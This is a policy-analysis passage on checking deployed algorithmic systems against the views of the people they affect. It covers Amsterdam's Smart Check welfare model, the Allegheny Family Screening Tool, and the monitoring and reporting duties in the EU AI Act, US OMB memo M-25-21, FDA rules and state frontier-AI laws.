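People who are sincere about what they want can still misjudge whether a system helps them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The Oxford participants who recommended chatbots after using GPT-4o are another example.

Evaluators in the Samiksha pilot said they found accuracy hard to judge. For the full evaluation, the organisers replaced the accuracy question with one about trust. An answer gets 3 points if the evaluator would trust it completely and 2 if they would check it first. In medicine, checking first is often wiser, so a model could gain points by sounding more certain than it should. Community members are the best judges of whether an answer is clear and fits their circumstances, but a doctor still has to judge whether it is safe.

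Invented questions differ from real ones too. Hamna and colleagues found that workers' questions were often less urgent than those people bring to a chatbot, and that the examples workers saw influenced what they wrote. After seeing a sample question about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. The team had also prepared 780 questions from the logs of a working health chatbot, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation. That is understandable, but a chatbot has to deal with vague messages. Karya describes the full programme's questions as "real-world queries", although workers wrote them for the evaluation.

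### Participation as a way to legitimise a system

An organisation can decide to build a system, consult people about its details, and then present the consultation as public approval. Critics of participation have made this objection for decades, in town planning as well as in AI. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), which favours participation, lists as one benefit that participation can "increase the acceptability of technologies". A critic would see this as the danger, because people may accept a harmful system more readily once someone has asked for their opinion.

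These measures can leave out whether an AI system should be used at all. Criteria for a good picture of a guide cane help people judge an image generator's output, but not whether to use the generator. Similarly, a patient who rates the clinic's replies has no box to tick for wanting the nurses' phone line back.

Defenders of participation reply that when communities are left out, the system goes ahead anyway and developers, or a model like GPT-4o, choose the criteria, which can lead to mistakes such as putting a screen on a braille device. They also want participation to begin earlier and carry more power. Mihalcea and colleagues would start from the problem, without assuming that AI is the solution, and Pranav and colleagues want people to ask whether to build a system before asking how. Mushkani's ledger would publicly record what each contribution changed and give community representatives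 the right to request a pause.

Mushkani concedes that the ledger cannot shift power by itself. The right to a pause depends on contracts and on the operator's cooperation, and an organisation could fill in every field for show. The reply is therefore convincing only where participants can change or stop a system, which one-off workshops do not allow. The consultations in Allegheny County and Amsterdam, both about algorithms in public services, are more informative on this point than any study of images. Timing matters a lot for the clinic, because patients can still argue against buying the ranking tool if the clinic consults them before it signs the contract.

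## Case reports from public services

People scored by a public service's AI system rarely use the system themselves, and they cannot take their case to another provider. Two such systems are documented well enough to compare the official measurements with the views of the people affected. Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to score families reported for child maltreatment.

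The arguments in both places mixed three kinds of disagreement. Some were about facts, such as whether the model finds more problems than a caseworker does. Others were about which errors matter most, with some people mainly fearing needless investigations and others missed problems. And some people thought the system should not exist, however accurate it became.

### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

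In 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the authorities, using an algorithm's risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer welfare algorithm.

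In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to prevent debts, since people who receive too much have to repay the excess. It projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

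Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They then had to decide what a fair result would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four common measures:

| Measure | Share that the model flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
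|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | of all applicants in the group, wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly, out of everyone it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants were worse off on the last measure. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

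Because of this choice, the city could have met its own standard with a model that many people would still have called unfair. The false positive share equals the false positive rate times the share of the group that needs no investigation. From the table, about 53 percent of Dutch applicants (13.7/25.9) and 40 percent of the others (17.7/43.9) needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistake would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation as a Dutch applicant who had made none.

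In 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

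The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion, and in tests the gap in false positives nearly disappeared. The developers did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

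Internal tests also suggested that the Smart Check model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the results of live use were in, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that Smart Check judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What happened in the live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, while the share that found a problem hardly changed. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

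The city's own account of the results, on the platform Openresearch.amsterdam, is different. In that account, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of accuracy are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, in which case the city could compare it only with an earlier period. The Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed the same applications.

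"Inconclusive" may be the right word for the result on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of them and 9 percent of the men, the ratio would be 1.22, but the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors. At 22 and 18 percent, the ratio would be the same and the difference would be two standard errors. So a ratio of this size could be due to chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. That would still have given little reassurance to a city that had promised to prevent discrimination.

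A likelier explanation for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that need investigation and 30 percent of those that do not. If 50 applications in 100 need it, the model flags 25 correctly and 15 wrongly. If only 7 in 100 need it, the model flags 3 or 4 correctly and 28 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed this problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

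### The Participation Council and the decision to stop

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, since late 2021. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. It also considered it discriminatory to use age as a variable, and objected to the lack of democratic control. The city dropped age and some other variables but continued the project. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

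Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. By then the city had spent roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city describes the role of citizen participation as crucial. The Participation Council did change the model, but the project continued for 20 months after the council called for it to stop, and ended only after the pilot had produced bad results.

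More data could have settled the factual disagreements. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing. In that time, the city could have given the same applications to caseworkers and the model to screen, and investigated a random sample of those that neither flagged. Without such a sample, outcomes would be known for only some of the cases.

Data can inform the disagreement about errors but cannot settle it. A longer pilot could have shown how many needless investigations the city carries out for each debt it prevents. Whether preventing one debt justifies 20 home visits is a question of values, and so is the choice among the four measures of fairness. An imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all four, because the groups differ in how often an application needs investigation.

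Even a perfect pilot would not have answered the objection to the system's existence. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Still, some objections of this kind rest partly on facts. The council's argument about proportionality would have been weaker if fraud had turned up in 30 percent of applications instead of 3.

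A drawback of the city's choice was that it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so, but she did not think this was a reason to automate it.

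Asking the general public would be a poor way to find out what benefit recipients think of AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

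### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports possible neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. A predictive tool uses hundreds of items from county records to predict whether the child will later enter foster care, and gives a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County (2019) describes the tool as an addition to the screener's judgement. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the county recommends an investigation when the score is 17 or higher and a child in the family is 16 or younger, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the county recommends against an investigation, but the screener can overrule this without approval. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they find.

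The county has a serious defence, because screeners without a tool also make harmful mistakes. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. The Allegheny tool uses records that the county already held, and people make the decisions. The county also commissioned an ethical review, which found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", and hired outside evaluators. Stanford University won the contract for the impact evaluation in a competition, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

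*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action afterwards, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to a news item from the tool's developers, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019), the evaluation found that accuracy improved and the gap between Black and white children in case openings narrowed after Allegheny County introduced the tool and related policy changes.

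Both definitions depend on what agencies and callers do, which is only a proxy for whether a child was safe. If the agency opens a case on a family whose real problem is poverty, the decision to investigate still counts as accurate. The tool predicts foster care placement, which has the same weakness because it is a decision by the authorities. NCCPR (2019), an American advocacy group, argues that such data conflate poverty with neglect. It also objects that the racial gap narrowed because the county opened cases on more white families. If many of those cases were needless, the county narrowed the gap by harming more white families.

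The second evaluation covered later outcomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports that the county removed fewer children from their homes and that racial differences shrank, perhaps to zero for removals. The county must always investigate another class of reports, so the tool cannot affect them at this stage. Removals fell less in that class, and the fall could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.801). This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after one, because a general decline in removals would have appeared in both classes. But an insignificant change in one class does not prove that the classes differ, and the county had changed its policies along with the tool. The evaluation's summary therefore credits the tool and the policies together.

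### A randomised trial in another county

The county's methodology report for version 2 of the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), includes a classification of hospital injuries, an outcome that does not depend on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills used hospital records as their main outcome in a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five workers could see the score for some families but not for others (*N* = 4,681), and they looked at it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

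Children whose cases came with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not send out investigators more often overall. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no detectable increase in harm, but this result is tentative because only 4 percent of the children were Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than they would have by following the scores mechanically, probably because the score freed them to discuss what had recently changed in a family.

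The trial is the best evidence for the county's position, though it took place elsewhere. In Allegheny a single screener consults a supervisor, whereas in the trial a whole team discussed each family. The trial was also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and used hospital data for the main outcome.

### How screeners changed the tool's racial disparities

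In 2022 a group of university researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming that it sent an investigator to every child it labelled high-risk. After publication, the county sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

| Share of children selected for investigation | Black | White | Gap in points |
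|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues stress that screeners reduced the disparity the tool would have produced by 10.8 points. The county could reply that it never proposed to run the tool alone. A third reading, based on the first two rows, is that the tool hardly changed the racial gap at this stage. The Stanford evaluations' finding of a narrower gap could still be correct, because they measured later steps such as case openings and removals. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped to build the tool, study the same question in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Grimon and Mills describe an earlier version of the paper as finding smaller disparities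 in the agency's interventions but less clear effects on children's welfare.

Correcting the data reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and screeners using it were right for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4 percent and the screeners 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The corrections involved routine details, such as children with more than one identification number and the rule for excluding families who already had an open case. Anyone who reads only the final percentages of an official evaluation cannot notice such problems.

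### Whose concerns entered the record

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined how official documents record public participation in three American cases. They read 22 documents, eight of them about Allegheny, and noted who speaks, how each document describes what people contributed, and what is missing.

In its FAQ, the county calls community engagement a priority and reports six meetings about the project. The process evaluation names the participants as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families appear in the documents only as the people whose data the tool processes. One recorded topic was whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters said it used only data the county already had.

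Pandey and Saxena contrast this with 2019 research by Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, in which affected families objected to the treatment of poverty as a sign of pathology. None of the eight documents records the county receiving, considering or rejecting this objection. Two of the tool's developers co-authored the 2019 research, so they knew of the objection.

Pandey and Saxena planned to include a community-produced document for each case, but all eight documents in the Allegheny set are official, so the evidence of what families said comes from outside the set. The lack of any mention of families in a document also does not prove that no parent attended a meeting. Pandey and Saxena repeat the older figures for racial disparity, 20 and 9 points, which Stapleton and colleagues had corrected four years earlier, but this does not affect their main finding about the record.

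They also claim that participation constrains an agency only when people have legal power outside it, and they invite counterexamples. Amsterdam is at best a partial counterexample. Its Participation Council had no power to stop the project, but the city recorded the council's demand to end it, whereas the Allegheny documents contain no comparable record.

### What data could settle in Allegheny

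A trial that tracked hospital outcomes could show whether the tool prevents injuries in Allegheny, although withholding scores would be harder to arrange now that screeners have used them for ten years. Researchers could also measure the tool's effect on racial gaps if they agreed in advance on which stage of the process to study and which records to include.

Disagreement about errors is more painful in child protection than in Amsterdam. A missed case can lead to a child's death, while a needless investigation frightens a family and may lead to a removal. Field data can show how often each error happens under different thresholds but, as in Amsterdam, not how to weigh one against the other. The two errors also often affect different people. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for finding out what the people concerned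 consider fair, which would at least make the weighting explicit.

Families' objection to the tool's use of poverty is partly factual. The tool relies on records of public services, so parents who asked the county for help may have more records in it than parents who paid a private therapist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) raises this concern, though it does not find that screeners' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would compound past injustice. Researchers could test whether families with equal rates of injury get different scores because one of them used public services. But someone could reasonably hold that a government should not treat a request for help as grounds for suspicion, and no outcome study would refute that view, even if the scores predicted injuries perfectly.

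### From two cases to a failure rate

Amsterdam consulted experts, chose a model that people could inspect, tested it for bias and corrected it, but the pilot still failed. This one well-documented case is enough to show that such steps do not guarantee a fair and effective system. The failure came partly from the training data, which contained far more suspicious applications than the city normally receives.

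Neither case shows how often such systems fail. Lighthouse Reports could examine Smart Check closely because Amsterdam released its code and documents at once, while in other investigations its reporters fought for more than a year to get similar material. Journalists also have little reason to spend eight months investigating a model that works. The Pulitzer Center article cites at least 11 cases in which American states used algorithms to distribute benefits, often with troubling results, but does not give the total number of systems in use.

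A random sample from a public register would be a better basis for a failure rate, but researchers would have to check each system's results themselves because they could not rely on the entries. Amsterdam last changed its entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

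## What deployers must collect and disclose

Outsiders could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam chose to release its code and documents. An operator that prefers not to disclose will mostly publish only what a law or a superior requires, and NIST's framework is voluntary. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act of 2024, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The clinic is a deployer of the advice tool it bought, while Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer of Smart Check.

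### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This should reveal later declines in performance as well as original faults. Some of the data come from deployers, who must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and pass information back to the provider. The online guide *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that a deployer takes over the provider's duties, including monitoring, if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it.

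The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which authorities can request but the public cannot. The European Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for the plans. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, two providers of similar software may then count different things as errors, which would make their results hard for an authority to compare. Article 72 does not mention affected communities or separate results for each group.

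Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The provider normally has 15 days to tell the authority of the country where the incident happened, or 10 if someone died. Injuries from AI medical devices fall under the older rules for devices. The duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for many harms no single case will show such a link.

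The clinic's own figures illustrate the problem. It counted 9 emergency admissions in 600 conversations with the tool and 5 in 600 on the old phone line. Suppose this difference were real and the tool prevented no admissions. It would then have caused 4 of the 9, so each admission would have a 44 percent chance of being due to the tool. If a system multiplies a risk by *r*, the share of cases that it caused is

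(*r* − 1)/*r*

The probability that a system caused a particular person's injury exceeds one half only if the system more than doubles the risk. A system that raised a common risk by 50 percent could cause thousands of additional injuries, yet any given injured person would more likely than not have been injured anyway. The increase is visible only in injury rates, which stay in the provider's monitoring data.

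Some high-risk systems are built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model. Since the amendments, the provider of such a system reports incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which must inform the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the harm occurred in Portugal, the Portuguese authority may not hear of it.

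### When the EU rules apply

Articles 72, 73 and 85 have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the amendments did not change. But the amendments postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Those parts now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Since only high-risk systems need monitoring plans and incident reports, these duties are in force but apply to almost no systems so far.

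A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are copies of the same model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city that put a system like Smart Check into service today and didn't change its design could therefore run it for more than three years without a monitoring plan.

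The main official reason for the delay was late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the duties themselves are excessive and that the delay only gives the EU more time.

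### Assessments and complaints

Article 27 applies from December 2027 to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. Before first using a listed high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment lists the groups likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority, and public authorities also put a summary in an EU database.

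This is a forecast, and Article 27 does not require anyone to check it later against field data. It also does not require deployers to consult the affected groups, although a non-binding recital suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council for two years, which is more than Article 27 would have required.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to an authority, whether or not they use the system. Authorities must take complaints into account, but the article does not give complainants a right to a ruling or require anyone to publish how many complaints a system has drawn. Dai and colleagues' sequential tests would need those numbers. From December 2027, deployers will have to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which might alert the patient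 whom the clinic's tool ranked last. The list includes emergency triage, but it is less clear whether it covers ranking patients for ordinary appointments.

### What US federal agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's executive office, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It does not bind companies or counties, so it does not apply to Allegheny's tool. It also creates no rights for the public.

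M-25-21 comes closer to requiring field evidence than the AI Act in several respects. Before deployment, an agency must test high-impact AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot see the code or the model, it must test the AI another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs. Its impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, a comparison that evaluations often lack. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor for changes in the system, the data and the context of use. An agency that fails to meet these minimum practices must stop using the AI.

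The duties towards affected people are weaker. These people get a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and agencies take feedback from users and the public "where appropriate". OMB recommends, but does not require, ways to collect this feedback, such as watching people use the system or holding public hearings. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the previous administration's memo explicitly required agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups, and M-25-21 does not repeat this requirement.

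A small pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The officer can waive a requirement that would interfere with critical operations. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of AI uses, along with summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. They do not have to publish their test results, impact assessments or monitoring data.

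### How agencies complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others. NASA was still working on monitoring for its only high-impact use. The State Department listed no information about appeals for two of its uses. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) were among those that had posted no update.

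Some agencies instead reclassified their tools as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. That may well have been right for office software, but it is harder to accept for tools that help to decide about people. M-25-21 lists screening of job applicants among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but in August the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably is not (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

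These disputes depend on how the words "principal basis" are read. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises DHS for keeping tools out of the stricter class on the ground that a person reviews the output. Under OMB's text, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the text also exempts output that does not really drive the decision. An agency could test whether a reviewer is independent of the tool by planting errors. The Kenyan clinical officers and Nigerian health workers often failed to filter out bad advice, which is a reason not to assume that reviewers are independent.

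DHS updated its inventory in June. One entry is for Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to identify people from photographs of their faces. In answer to a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the entry reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes notes that the entry gives no results and no error rate. In February, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that the department's January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS has failed to meet even the minimal standards. But an inventory could satisfy every requirement and still not show how often the app identifies the wrong person, because it has no field for that number.

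### Medical devices and frontier models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, and many of the reports go into a public database. As with Article 73, reporting depends on someone suspecting the device. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request imposed no new duties.

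State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They also include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has a similar law, which is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

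Everyday harm to a particular community falls outside these definitions. If a chatbot regularly gave Dari speakers worse medical advice, SB 53 would not require its developer to report this, no matter how many people it affected over a year.

| Rule | Who collects or reports | What triggers a report | Must they consult affected people? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider, with data from deployers | None, since monitoring is continuous | No | Nothing by default |
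| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident linked to the system | No | Nothing by default |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | First use of the system | No | A summary, from public authorities |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone who complains | A suspected breach of the Act | Does not apply | Nothing by default |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The yearly inventory, or a waiver | "Where appropriate" | The inventory, waivers and reclassifications |
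| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | A death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | No | Many individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | No | Safety frameworks and, from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary |

### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

The EU justified its amendments partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected", particularly for smaller companies. Cost is a fair reason to cut paperwork that nobody uses, but one of the EU's cuts is harder to defend. A provider who decides that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk still has to register it, but the public entry no longer includes a summary of the reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but outsiders lose the information they would need to notice the kind of relabelling that happened in Washington. On the cost of the US rules,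 Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding code or training data, but a poor one for withholding an error rate, which gives a competitor very little. M-25-21 lets agencies keep code private if a contract requires it. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed how weak Epic's sepsis model was by comparing its scores with patients' records, without needing its code. Outside access also protects operators from their own mistakes. In Allegheny, the accuracy comparison between the tool and the screeners reversed once researchers used corrected data.

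Privacy is the most serious of the three objections. Comparing groups requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which the EU's amendments now let deployers process to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Deployers are not obliged to look for bias, however. The safeguards also require them to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so a clinic that closed a gap between groups would have to collect the data again to see whether it had reopened. Nor may deployers pass the data to anyone else, so they cannot use this provision to have an independent body check the data.

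Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation that the Act requires, and that authority has to obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies could then examine a small group's results without making them public, provided that the company had recorded those results separately.
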